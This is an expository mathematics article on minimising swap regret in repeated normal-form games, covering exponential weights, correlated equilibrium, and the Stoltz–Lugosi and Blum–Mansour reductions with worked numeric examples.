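# Minimising swap regret in normal-form games: the Blum–Mansour and Stoltz–Lugosi reductions

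## Regret, correlated equilibrium and what an efficient learner must achieve

A player's swap regret in a repeated game is the most the player could have gained, in hindsight, by following one rule of the form "whenever you played this action, play that one instead", where the rule can name a different replacement for each action. The concept comes from online learning, the part of computer science that studies repeated decisions in an unpredictable environment. It matters to game theory because, when all players keep their swap regret low, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Robert Aumann introduced this solution concept, which is more permissive than Nash equilibrium, in 1974.

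Low swap regret is harder to achieve than ordinary low regret, which compares the player only with the best single action. In 2005 Gilles Stoltz and Gábor Lugosi, and independently Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, published reductions that turn algorithms with the ordinary guarantee into algorithms with a stronger one. A reduction solves a new problem by calling a solver for an old one. Both reductions apply to normal-form games, in which each player picks one action from a finite list and all players pick at once.

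### Three kinds of regret

A learner has N actions and plays for T rounds. In round t it picks a probability distribution pₜ over the actions. A loss vector ℓₜ then assigns each action a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner incurs the expected loss Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(i). Under full information, the learner sees the whole vector afterwards. The losses can follow any pattern across rounds. In a game, they depend on the actions of the other players, who may be reacting to the learner.

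When losses can be arbitrary, no learner can guarantee that it will match the best sequence of actions. Blum and Mansour show this in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* by assigning loss 0 in each round to the action the learner gives the least probability, and loss 1 to all the others. The learner then loses at least 1 − 1/N per round, while some sequence of actions has zero loss. A useful notion of regret therefore has to compare the learner with a smaller set of alternatives.

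External regret allows N alternatives, one for each action that the learner might have played throughout:

External regret = Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(i) − minⱼ Σₜ ℓₜ(j)

Internal regret allows N(N−1) alternatives, one for each ordered pair of distinct actions. The alternative for the pair (i, j) moves to j whatever probability the learner put on i, and leaves the rest alone:

Internal regret = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₜ pₜ(i)(ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(j))

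Swap regret allows every function F from actions to actions. There are Nᴺ of these, since each of the N actions can go to any of N places:

Swap regret = max over F of Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i)(ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(F(i))) = Σᵢ maxⱼ Σₜ pₜ(i)(ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(j))

The second equality holds because the replacement for each action can be chosen separately, so the best F maps each action to its best replacement.

Swap regret is at least as large as external regret and internal regret, because a constant function F gives the comparison with a single fixed action, and a function that changes only one action gives an internal deviation. The last formula writes swap regret as a sum of N terms, each at most the internal regret, so swap regret is at most N times internal regret, and so is external regret. External regret gives no such bound on the other two.

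### Exponential weights

External regret is easier to minimise than swap regret, and the reductions use an algorithm for it as a subroutine, called the base learner. This algorithm must randomise, because an adversary can assign loss 1 to the action that a deterministic learner is about to play and 0 to the rest. Over T rounds, the learner then loses T in total, while at least one of the N actions has a total loss of at most T/N.

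The standard choice is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, which goes back to work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Every action starts with weight 1. After each round the learner multiplies the weight of action i by 1 − ηℓₜ(i), where η is a small learning rate, and in the next round it plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. (A common variant multiplies by e to the power −ηℓₜ(i) instead, with much the same behaviour.)

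The analysis tracks the total weight, which starts at N. Each round removes a share of it equal to η times the learner's expected loss in that round. If the learner's total loss is L, the weight left at the end is therefore at most N·exp(−ηL). But the total is also at least the weight of the best action, and if that action has total loss L*, its weight is at least exp(−ηL* − η²T) as long as η ≤ 1/2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

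L ≤ L* + ηT + (ln N)/η

Setting η = √(ln N / T) balances the two error terms and bounds the external regret by 2√(T ln N) when T is at least 4 ln N. No algorithm can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor. To bring the average regret per round down to ε, exponential weights needs about 4 ln N / ε² rounds, which is roughly 2,800 for a thousand actions and ε = 0.1. Because this number grows only logarithmically with N, even a much larger set of actions requires few additional rounds.

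### Small external regret, large internal regret

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give an example with three actions in which exponential weights does well by the external measure and badly by the internal one. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the losses are:

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second third | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
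| Last third | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

A has the lowest cumulative loss until B catches up at the end of the second third. Exponential weights therefore plays A for nearly all of the first two thirds and B for nearly all of the last, taking on the order of √T rounds to switch. The algorithm's total loss is about 2T/9. B, the best single action, also has a total loss of 2T/9, so external regret is negligible relative to T.

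In the last third, however, C would have incurred no loss, while B incurred a loss of 1/6 per round. Replacing B with C wherever the learner played B would have reduced its total loss by about T/18, which is linear in T. The learner does not switch to C because its weights depend on cumulative losses, and C lost too much in the first two thirds to catch up. It keeps no separate record of how the alternatives performed in the rounds when it played B.

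Three is the smallest number of actions for which a learner can have low external regret but high swap regret. With two actions, the only function other than the identity and the constant functions is the one that exchanges the actions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) observe in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that its regret is exactly the sum of the regrets of the two constant functions, so swap regret is at most twice any bound on external regret.

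### From regret to equilibrium

A correlated equilibrium can be described using a mediator, who draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from the mediator's recommendation while the others follow theirs. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, uses the example of a traffic light where two drivers meet at a crossing. Going while the other stops is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and if both go each gets −5. The light shows green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. Both drivers obey, because the driver with a red light would get −5 instead of 0 by going, and the driver with a green light would get 0 instead of 1 by stopping. Exactly one driver goes, and each is equally likely to be the one.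 Independent random choices could not produce this pattern, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

In an ε-correlated equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε on average by applying any function F to their recommendations. Swap regret considers the same set of deviations, and its link to correlated equilibrium takes only a few lines to prove.

Suppose that every player's swap regret after T rounds is at most R. Let Q be the average play: pick one of the T rounds uniformly at random, then draw each player's action independently from the distribution that the player used in that round. Take one player and one function F. In round t the player's loss vector ℓₜ lists the expected loss of each action against the others' distributions. Under Q, then, the expected saving from applying F to the recommendations is

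(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i)(ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(F(i)))

The sum is the regret with respect to F, which is at most R. No player can gain more than R/T, so Q is an (R/T)-correlated equilibrium. The same result holds for the actions the players draw, up to sampling noise that vanishes as T grows.

The theorem concerns the average of play, not the play in any late round. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the players cycle forever through the six outcomes that are not ties, yet the average of their play is a correlated equilibrium.

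If the players only have low external regret, the same proof with constant functions F gives the weaker conclusion that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. The difference matters little in two-player zero-sum games, where low external regret already guarantees each player close to the value of the game, but it can matter a lot in other games. In Hartline's game, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6. Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because following the advice averages 0 and no fixed action does better, since always playing paper or always playing scissors produces ties half the time. But a player who hears "paper" knows that the other has scissors, and should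 play rock. Barakat notes that coarse equilibria can even put all their weight on strictly dominated actions, those that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Low swap regret rules this out, because the learner's average weight on actions whose loss always exceeds some alternative's by at least δ is at most R/(δT).

Correlated equilibrium is also an attractive target because it is easier to compute than Nash equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists. A linear program finds a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The table grows exponentially with the number of players (ten players with ten actions each make ten billion entries), but a learner needs only its own N losses in each round.

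The first proof that learning can lead to correlated equilibrium used forecasts instead of regret. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) let each player forecast the opponent's next move and play a best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that over all the rounds with the same forecast, the opponent's actual frequencies approach that forecast. In every round where a player chose action x, x was a best response to the forecast, so x is also a best response to the average of those forecasts. Calibration then implies that, in the limit, x is a best response to the opponent's actual frequencies in those rounds, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. No deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence, but Foster and Vohra construct a randomised one that is calibrated whatever the opponent does. Their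 theorem holds only in the limit and gives no bound on the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, credit them with the earlier procedure and offer a simpler one, regret matching.

### Resistance to a strategic opponent

There is a second reason to want low swap regret, which applies even if the other player is not learning at all. An opponent who knows that it faces a learning algorithm may try to steer it. The natural yardstick is the Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent would get by publicly committing to its best fixed mixed strategy and letting the learner respond optimally. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any learner with low external regret. The question is whether it can get more.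 Hartline works through a game in which it can, with the opponent's payoff first in each cell and δ a small positive number:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, δ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Down against Right, but Right is a best response only if the opponent plays Up at least half the time. The opponent then earns nothing on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0. If the opponent instead plays Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second, a learner using exponential weights settles on Left, then moves to Right soon after the change. It stays there almost to the end because Mid's losses from the first half still hold down its cumulative payoff. The opponent averages about 1 per round over the whole game. The learner has large internal regret, since Mid would have earned it 1 in nearly every round in which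 it played Right.

Low swap regret protects a learner against this manipulation. Over the rounds in which the learner plays an action b, the opponent has some average mixed strategy α. If those rounds are a substantial share of the total, low swap regret means that b is nearly a best response to α, so the opponent's average payoff over them cannot much exceed the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues use this to bound the opponent's total payoff. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove conversely that if an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of losses, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more in total than it would by getting the Stackelberg value every round. Low swap regret is therefore both necessary and sufficient for protection against this manipulation in two-player normal-form games.

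The equivalence fails when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that independent learners can be manipulated as a group even if each has low swap regret. The paper constructs algorithms that prevent such manipulation, but they have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. It also proves that no polynomial-time algorithms can prevent it under a standard complexity assumption.

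### What counts as efficient

Two demands make a swap-regret algorithm efficient. The computation in each round should take time polynomial in N, and the number of rounds needed to bring average swap regret down to ε should be polynomial in N and 1/ε. (In sequential games, where N can be exponential in the size of the game's description, this standard is too lax.)

The obvious approach, running exponential weights with each of the Nᴺ functions F as an expert, needs few enough rounds but too much computation. About 4N ln N / ε² rounds would be enough, because the regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, and ln(Nᴺ) is N ln N. But the algorithm would have to store and update a weight for every function, and with only 20 actions there are about 10²⁶ functions. Blum and Mansour point out in *From External to Internal Regret* that applying Stoltz and Lugosi's method directly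 to swap regret has the same problem, taking time of order at least Nᴺ.

Using these experts is also circular. An ordinary expert's advice is available before the learner moves, but the expert for F recommends the learner's own distribution pₜ with its probabilities moved between actions according to F. The learner would therefore need to know pₜ to get the advice it is supposed to use to compute pₜ.

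The count of Nᴺ functions seems to overstate the difficulty, because the saving from any F is a sum of N terms taken from the same table of N² numbers Σₜ pₜ(i)(ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(j)), one for each pair of actions. A learner that keeps the entries of this table small therefore keeps the saving from every F small. Stoltz and Lugosi run a single base learner over the pairs, while Blum and Mansour assign a separate base learner to each row. Both resolve the circularity by choosing pₜ as a fixed point.

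## The Stoltz–Lugosi reduction: one learner over pairs of actions

Stoltz and Lugosi's reduction minimises internal regret with a single base learner. It treats each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of distinct actions as an imaginary expert. The expert for the pair i→j plays the learner's own distribution, but with all of i's probability moved to j. If the learner plays (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for instance, the expert 1→2 plays (0, 0.8, 0.2). Internal regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best such expert. To keep it low, the learner has to do nearly as well as the best expert, which is the problem that external-regret algorithms solve.

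### The construction

Write pₜ[i→j] for the distribution pₜ after moving i's probability to j. In the form that *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives the method, each round has four steps:

1. The base learner assigns every pair a weight wₜ(i→j). The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.
2. The learner finds a distribution pₜ that equals the weighted average of its own modifications: pₜ = Σ wₜ(i→j) pₜ[i→j], where the sum runs over all pairs.
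3. The learner plays pₜ and sees the loss vector ℓₜ.
4. The learner passes each pair's loss to the base learner. The loss of i→j is the expected loss of pₜ[i→j], which is the learner's own loss minus pₜ(i)(ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(j)).

The base learner computes the weights from the losses of earlier rounds, without using the experts' current distributions, which depend on pₜ. The weights are therefore already known when the learner chooses pₜ, so the second step is not circular and pₜ is the only unknown in the equation.

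The equation is also linear. Since pₜ[i→j] differs from pₜ only in the entries for i and j, most terms cancel, and for each action i there remains

pₜ(i) Σⱼ wₜ(i→j) = Σₖ pₜ(k) wₜ(k→i)

The left side is the probability that the experts, taken together, move away from i, and the right side is the probability that they move to i. The learner needs a distribution for which these are equal at every action.

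Such a distribution always exists. Build an N×N matrix Q whose entry in row i and column j is wₜ(i→j) for i ≠ j, and choose the diagonal entries so that each row sums to 1. No entry is negative, so Q is the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The balance condition becomes pₜ = pₜQ, so pₜ must be a stationary distribution of the chain, and every finite Markov chain has one. If the base learner is exponential weights, every pair has positive weight, so the chain can move from any action to any other in one step and the stationary distribution is unique. A learner can compute it in time polynomial in N.

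### Why the two regrets are equal

The proof needs only the fact that expected loss is linear: the loss of a weighted average of distributions is the weighted average of their losses. Applied to the fixed-point equation, this gives

Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(i) = Σ wₜ(i→j) · (loss of pₜ[i→j])

On the left is the learner's loss in round t, and on the right is the base learner's. The two are equal in every round, so their totals are equal as well. The base learner's external regret is therefore the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best pair:

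maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₜ (loss of pₜ − loss of pₜ[i→j]) = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₜ pₜ(i)(ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ(j))

This is the learner's internal regret. Any bound on the base learner's external regret also bounds the internal regret, with no extra constant factor.

The variant of exponential weights that multiplies each weight by exp(−η · loss) has external regret at most √(T ln M / 2) against M experts when the learning rate η is well chosen. Here M = N(N−1) < N², so ln M < 2 ln N and the internal regret is at most √(T ln N). This guarantees an average internal regret of at most ε after ln N / ε² rounds, twice as many as the exponential-weights bound requires for external regret over N actions.

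The base learner needs an external-regret guarantee that holds even if an adversary sees its current weights before setting the losses, because the pairs' losses depend on pₜ, which in turn depends on those weights. Exponential weights qualifies because its bound holds for every sequence of loss vectors, including those chosen in response to its weights. An algorithm whose guarantee covers only losses fixed in advance might not qualify.

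In the earlier three-action example, ordinary exponential weights never switches from B to C in the last third of the game. The pair learner also plays A for most of the first two thirds and then turns to B. But the pair B→C changes almost nothing while the learner plays A, so the pair has little loss to make up when the last third begins. The pair's advantage grows as soon as the learner plays B, and the learner moves to C on the order of √T rounds later.

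### A worked round

Take three actions, and suppose that the base learner's weights are 0.2 for 1→2, 0.1 for 1→3, 0.1 for 2→1, 0.2 for 2→3, 0.2 for 3→1 and 0.2 for 3→2. The balance condition for action 1 is

0.3 p(1) = 0.1 p(2) + 0.2 p(3)

Together with the condition for action 2 and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, this gives p = (0.32, 0.40, 0.28). As a check, the flow out of action 1 is 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096, and the flow into it is 0.040 + 0.056 = 0.096.

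Now let the losses be (1, 0, 0.5). The learner's expected loss is 0.32 + 0.14 = 0.46, and the six experts do as follows:

| Pair | Weight | Modified distribution | Change in loss | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 0.2 | (0, 0.72, 0.28) | −0.32 | −0.064 |
| 1→3 | 0.1 | (0, 0.40, 0.60) | −0.16 | −0.016 |
| 2→1 | 0.1 | (0.72, 0, 0.28) | +0.40 | +0.040 |
| 2→3 | 0.2 | (0.32, 0, 0.68) | +0.20 | +0.040 |
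| 3→1 | 0.2 | (0.60, 0.40, 0) | +0.14 | +0.028 |
| 3→2 | 0.2 | (0.32, 0.68, 0) | −0.14 | −0.028 |

The last column sums to zero, so the base learner's loss is also 0.46. Other losses would change the individual entries but not their sum, because the flows balance before the learner sees any losses.

Without the fixed point, the learner's loss could exceed the weighted average loss of the six modifications. If the learner had played each action with probability 1/3, it would have lost 0.5, while the weighted average would have been only about 0.483. This gap adds to internal regret on top of the base learner's own regret, so an adversary that could produce such a gap in every round would make internal regret grow linearly with T.

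The base learner then updates its weights with a learning rate of 0.5, which raises the weight of 1→2 to about 0.23 and lowers that of 2→1 to about 0.08. The new fixed point is roughly (0.26, 0.46, 0.28), so the learner has moved probability from the action with the largest loss to the one with zero loss.

### Other ways to arrive at the same algorithm

The idea behind the zero in the last column predates the reduction. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* also derives an internal-regret algorithm from a potential function, which combines the learner's regrets for all N(N−1) pairs into a single number. The learner weights each pair by how fast the potential grows with that pair's regret, then picks pₜ so that the weighted sum of the new regrets cannot be positive. This requirement is called Blackwell's condition, after David Blackwell's work on repeated games in the 1950s. With an exponential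 potential, the algorithm is the same as the reduction with exponential weights as base learner, but the reduction's proof gives a bound half as large. The reduction is also more flexible, since its base learner does not have to come from a potential.

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games*, present the method as a case of a more general template by Gordon, Greenwald and Marks. The template covers Φ-regret, which is regret against any chosen set Φ of maps from strategies to strategies. It combines an external-regret algorithm that selects a map from Φ, or a mixture of such maps, with a procedure that finds a fixed point, a strategy the selected map leaves unchanged. For internal regret, Φ consists of the N(N−1) maps that move one action's probability to another, together with their mixtures.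 Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable base learner, the algorithm is equivalent to external-regret learning over directed trees. For other kinds of strategy, Φ may be too large for an efficient base learner, or the fixed points may be hard to compute.

### Origin in portfolio selection

Stoltz and Lugosi's work began with investment. *Internal Regret in On-Line Portfolio Selection* (2003; journal version 2005) extended internal regret to an investor who divides their wealth among N stocks in each period. Here the distribution pₜ gives the fraction of wealth in each stock. If the price of stock i changes by a factor xₜ(i), the investor's wealth is multiplied by Σᵢ pₜ(i)xₜ(i), and the loss is minus the logarithm of this sum. Blum and Mansour describe the corresponding regret: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead."

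The usual benchmark in this field is the best constantly rebalanced portfolio, which restores the same fraction of wealth in each stock at the start of every period. It can do much better than any single stock. Suppose that one stock never changes in price while another alternately doubles and halves. Neither gains anything over two periods, but an investor who starts each period with half of their wealth in each stock gains 50 per cent and then loses 25 per cent, for a net gain of 12.5 per cent. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls an algorithm universal if its regret against every constantly rebalanced portfolio grows more slowly than T, whatever the market does. Some of Stoltz and Lugosi's strategies combine low internal regret with wealth close to this benchmark.

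The reduction is particularly simple for an investor. The base learner in effect opens N(N−1) accounts, one for each pair, puts one dollar in each, and never moves money between them. The account for i→j always invests according to the learner's current portfolio with i's share moved to j. The weight of a pair is its account's share of the total wealth. By the fixed-point equation, the learner's portfolio is identical to the combined portfolio of all the accounts, so a learner who also starts with one dollar always has exactly the average wealth of the accounts. No account can be worth more than N(N−1) times this average. With 30 stocks this factor is 870, and it does not grow with time. The internal regret is therefore at most ln 870, or about 6.8, over any number of periods, and the difference in average growth rate tends to zero.

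Stoltz and Lugosi also tested their strategies on real stock-exchange data, where the strategies usually earned better returns than some known investment algorithms. The theory does not predict this result, because low internal regret limits how much the investor could have gained by modifying their own portfolio but does not determine which of two algorithms earns more on a given price record. The experiments do suggest that the guarantee need not reduce returns much in practice.

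### Convex losses and continuous strategy sets

The logarithmic loss in the portfolio problem is convex but not linear. The proof still works, because for a convex loss the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. The learner therefore loses no more than the base learner in each round, and its internal regret is at most the base learner's external regret. Blum and Mansour point out that Stoltz and Lugosi's approach applies to any convex loss, while the Blum–Mansour reduction covers only linear ones. This difference matters when the strategy itself is a quantity or a price, but not in a normal-form game, where a player's expected loss is linear in their mixed strategy.

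Hart and Schmeidler extended correlated equilibrium to games with infinitely many strategies. In *Learning correlated equilibria in games with compact sets of strategies* (2005, journal version 2007), Stoltz and Lugosi prove that the long-run frequencies of play still approach the correlated equilibria if each player has a convex and compact strategy set (in finite dimensions, compact means closed and bounded) and uses a suitable regret-minimising strategy.

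The fixed-point argument uses both conditions. With infinitely many strategies, the experts are continuous maps from the strategy set to itself instead of pairs of actions. Because the set is convex, a weighted average of these maps also maps the set to itself. The set is also compact, so by Brouwer's theorem the averaged map leaves some point unchanged, and the learner can play that point. Although there are infinitely many continuous maps, a countable list can approximate all of them as closely as desired, so the learner can add maps from the list gradually.

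This generality makes the fixed point harder to compute. In a normal-form game, a player can find it by solving N linear equations, but in the general setting Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that it exists and gives no fast way to find it. The convergence result also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound the number of rounds a player needs to reach a given accuracy.

### The price of swap regret

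This method can give a bound on swap regret in two ways. The one that takes less computation leaves the algorithm unchanged. Swap regret is at most N times internal regret, so it is at most N√(T ln N). This is worse by a factor of √N than the bound of order √(TN ln N) that Blum and Mansour achieve in polynomial time. The factor of N may be pessimistic in a particular game, since swap regret reaches N times internal regret only if every action has a replacement that would have saved the maximum amount. But the guarantee for individual pairs does not rule out this case.

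The other way is to replace the pairs with all Nᴺ functions from actions to actions. The weights again define a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving from i to j is the total weight of the functions that send i to j. The same proof bounds swap regret by √(TN ln N / 2).

For 100 actions and a target of ε = 0.1, the bound for the pair method requires about 4.6 million rounds, while the bound for the method with all functions requires about 23,000. But a learner that stores one weight per function would need 10²⁰⁰ weights.

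The number of rounds the first route needs to reach an approximate correlated equilibrium depends on how approximation is defined. Anagnostides and colleagues call a distribution an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by replacing a single action with another. By that definition, low internal regret is enough, and ln N / ε² rounds suffice. The factor N appears only under the stricter definition that Blum and Mansour use, which lets a player replace all their actions at once. The two definitions agree when ε is zero.

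The exponential running time of the second route is avoidable. Under exponential weights, the weight of F depends on its total loss, which is the sum over actions i of Σₜ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(F(i)). The weight is therefore a product of N factors, one for each action. Row i of the transition matrix then depends only on the losses Σₜ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(j) of the replacements j for action i, so a learner can compute all the rows from N² numbers. Each row is what exponential weights would produce if run on its own with the losses in each round scaled by pₜ(i). Blum and Mansour's reduction has this form, with one learner for each action, and allows any suitable external-regret algorithm to replace exponential weights.

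## The Blum–Mansour reduction: one learner for each action

Blum and Mansour's reduction uses N base learners, one for each action. Base learner i chooses where to send the probability that would otherwise go to action i. Swap regret is a sum of N independent terms, one for each action, so each base learner can treat its own term as an ordinary external-regret problem. The reduction then uses a fixed point to combine the N proposals into a single distribution to play.

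### The construction

Blum and Mansour call the algorithm that combines the base learners, and that actually plays, the master. Each round has four steps:

1. Each base learner i proposes a distribution over the N actions. The master writes it down as row i of an N×N matrix Qₜ, so that Qₜ(i, j) is the probability that base learner i gives to action j.
2. The master finds a distribution pₜ with pₜ = pₜQₜ.
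3. The master plays pₜ and sees the loss vector ℓₜ.
4. The master sends base learner i the vector pₜ(i)ℓₜ, which is the true loss vector with every entry multiplied by the probability of action i.

As in the pair method, pₜ is a stationary distribution of the Markov chain with transition matrix Qₜ. Suppose there are two actions, and base learner 1 gives action 1 probability x while base learner 2 gives it probability y. The master then plays action 1 with probability y/(1 − x + y), which is 0.75 for x = 0.9 and y = 0.3. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) uses this formula in its analysis of the reduction. With more actions, the master has to solve a system of linear equations, which the next section covers.

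Because of the fixed point, the master can choose its action in two equivalent ways. It can draw an action directly from pₜ, or it can pick base learner i with probability pₜ(i) and let that learner draw the action from row i of Qₜ. The second procedure selects action j with probability Σᵢ pₜ(i)Qₜ(i, j), which equals pₜ(j) because pₜ = pₜQₜ.

The second procedure explains the scaling in step 4. It selects base learner i with probability pₜ(i), so if that learner chooses j, it contributes pₜ(i)ℓₜ(j) to the expected loss. Over the whole game, base learner i's scaled losses for action j add up to Σₜ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(j), which is also what the master would have lost on action i's share of the probability if it had always moved that share to j. The best fixed action that base learner i is measured against is therefore the best replacement for action i.

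In the three-action example of the first section, ordinary exponential weights used a single record of losses, and C's heavy losses in the first two thirds of the game kept the learner on B. The reduction gives each base learner its own record. The master puts nearly all its probability on A during the first two thirds, so C's losses in that period go almost entirely to base learner A. Base learner B therefore starts the last third with almost no recorded loss for C. As base learner A begins to send probability to B, base learner B sends it on to C, and the master reaches C within O(√T) rounds.

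### A worked round

Take three actions, and suppose that the base learners propose the rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The fixed point is p = (6/18, 7/18, 5/18). To check the first entry, the probability arriving at action 1 is

(6 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2)/18 = 6/18

Now let the losses be (1, 0, 0.5). The master's expected loss is (6 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 5 × 0.5)/18 = 8.5/18, or about 0.47. The table compares two ways of dividing this loss among the three actions.

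| i | p(i) | Loss of row i before scaling | Loss of base learner i | Master's loss from playing i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/18 | 0.65 | 3.9/18 | 6/18 |
| 2 | 7/18 | 0.30 | 2.1/18 | 0 |
| 3 | 5/18 | 0.50 | 2.5/18 | 2.5/18 |
| Total | 1 | | 8.5/18 | 8.5/18 |

The two totals agree, although the entries for actions 1 and 2 differ. Base learner 1 loses less than the master does on action 1, because it puts probability 0.4 on other actions. Base learner 2 loses more than the master does on action 2, because it puts some probability on worse actions.

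Suppose the base learners use exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.5. Base learner 1 receives the loss vector (0.33, 0, 0.17), and its row becomes roughly (0.56, 0.34, 0.10). The other two rows also shift towards action 2. The new fixed point is about (0.29, 0.43, 0.28), and the master would now lose about 0.43 on the same losses.

### Why swap regret is at most the sum of the external regrets

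Let Rᵢ be a bound on the external regret of base learner i on the scaled losses it receives. By the definition of external regret, for every action j,

Σₜ pₜ(i) Σₖ Qₜ(i, k)ℓₜ(k) ≤ Σₜ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(j) + Rᵢ

Choose any function F from actions to actions. The inequality holds for every j, so it holds for j = F(i). Setting j = F(i) in each base learner's inequality and adding up all N of them gives

Σₜ Σᵢ Σₖ pₜ(i)Qₜ(i, k)ℓₜ(k) ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(F(i)) + Σᵢ Rᵢ

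The sum of pₜ(i)Qₜ(i, k) over i is pₜ(k) by the fixed-point equation, so the left side is Σₜ Σₖ pₜ(k)ℓₜ(k), the master's total loss. The first term on the right is the loss the master would have incurred by applying F to its whole history of play. Since F was arbitrary, the master's swap regret is at most R₁ + … + R_N.

The proof treats the base learners as black boxes, so they can run different algorithms. A better external-regret algorithm immediately gives a better swap-regret algorithm, which Blum and Mansour regard as a strength of the method. As in the pair method, the base learners' external-regret guarantees must hold even when the losses depend on their proposals. Exponential weights has such a guarantee.

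The proof bounds the sum of the regrets over all actions, but it does not bound the regret of action i by Rᵢ alone. In the worked round, base learner 1's loss was well below the master's loss from playing action 1, and base learner 2's loss exceeded the master's loss from playing action 2 by the same amount. The proof therefore gives no better bound on the regret from replacing a single action than the whole sum.

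Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, presents the reduction as a special case of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks's template for Φ-regret. Here the maps are all N×N matrices whose rows are probability distributions. The rows can be chosen independently, and the loss is a sum of one term per row, so an external-regret algorithm over the matrices can treat each row as a separate problem and use one of the N base learners to solve it.

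### From N√(T log N) to √(TN log N)

The scaled losses still lie between 0 and 1, so each base learner satisfies the general bound for exponential weights, Rᵢ ≤ 2√(T ln N). Summing this over the N learners gives a swap regret of at most 2N√(T ln N). Blum and Mansour prove a bound of this order in their textbook chapter and leave the improvement to √(TN log N) as an exercise.

The first bound is loose because it treats every base learner as if the master played its action with certainty in every round. The master's action probabilities sum to 1 in each round. Let nᵢ = Σₜ pₜ(i) be the expected number of rounds in which the master plays action i, so that the nᵢ sum to T. If the master seldom plays an action, that action's base learner has a small total loss and therefore cannot accumulate much regret.

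To use this, return to the analysis of exponential weights. For a learning rate η of at most 1/2, it bounded external regret by (ln N)/η + ηT. The term ηT came from the squares of the best action's losses, each of which is at most 1. The losses of base learner i in round t are at most pₜ(i), so their squares are at most pₜ(i)², which is no larger than pₜ(i). Replacing T by the sum of these quantities gives

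Rᵢ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηnᵢ

If all the base learners use the same η, adding up the N bounds gives

Swap regret ≤ (N ln N)/η + ηT

Hait, Li and colleagues (2025) state the guarantee in this form in *Comparator-Adaptive Φ-Regret*. Setting η = √(N ln N / T) balances the two terms and gives a swap regret of at most 2√(TN ln N) when T is at least 4N ln N.

The average swap regret per round falls to ε after 4N ln N / ε² rounds. For 100 actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 184,000 rounds, compared with 18.4 million from the first bound. The variant of exponential weights that multiplies each weight by exp(−η · loss) has a better constant. It bounds each base learner's regret by (ln N)/η plus η/8 times the sum of the squared loss ranges, so the swap regret is at most √(TN ln N / 2), and about 23,000 rounds are enough in the same example.

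Exponential weights needs 4 ln N / ε² rounds to reach the same target for external regret, so by the same analysis the stronger guarantee for swap regret needs N times as many rounds. Blum and Mansour note that two players in a zero-sum game can approach optimal play in a number of rounds that grows like log N, while the reduction needs on the order of N log N rounds to approach a correlated equilibrium in a general game. A later section covers how far any algorithm can reduce this factor of N.

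Blum and Mansour's own derivation uses base learners whose regret bounds depend on the loss of the best action. Let Lᵢ be the total scaled loss of base learner i's best action. Some external-regret algorithms guarantee regret of order √(Lᵢ log N) + log N without needing Lᵢ as an input. The Lᵢ add up to at most T, and the sum of N square roots is largest when the numbers under them are equal, so Σᵢ √Lᵢ ≤ √(NT). The swap regret is again of order √(TN log N).

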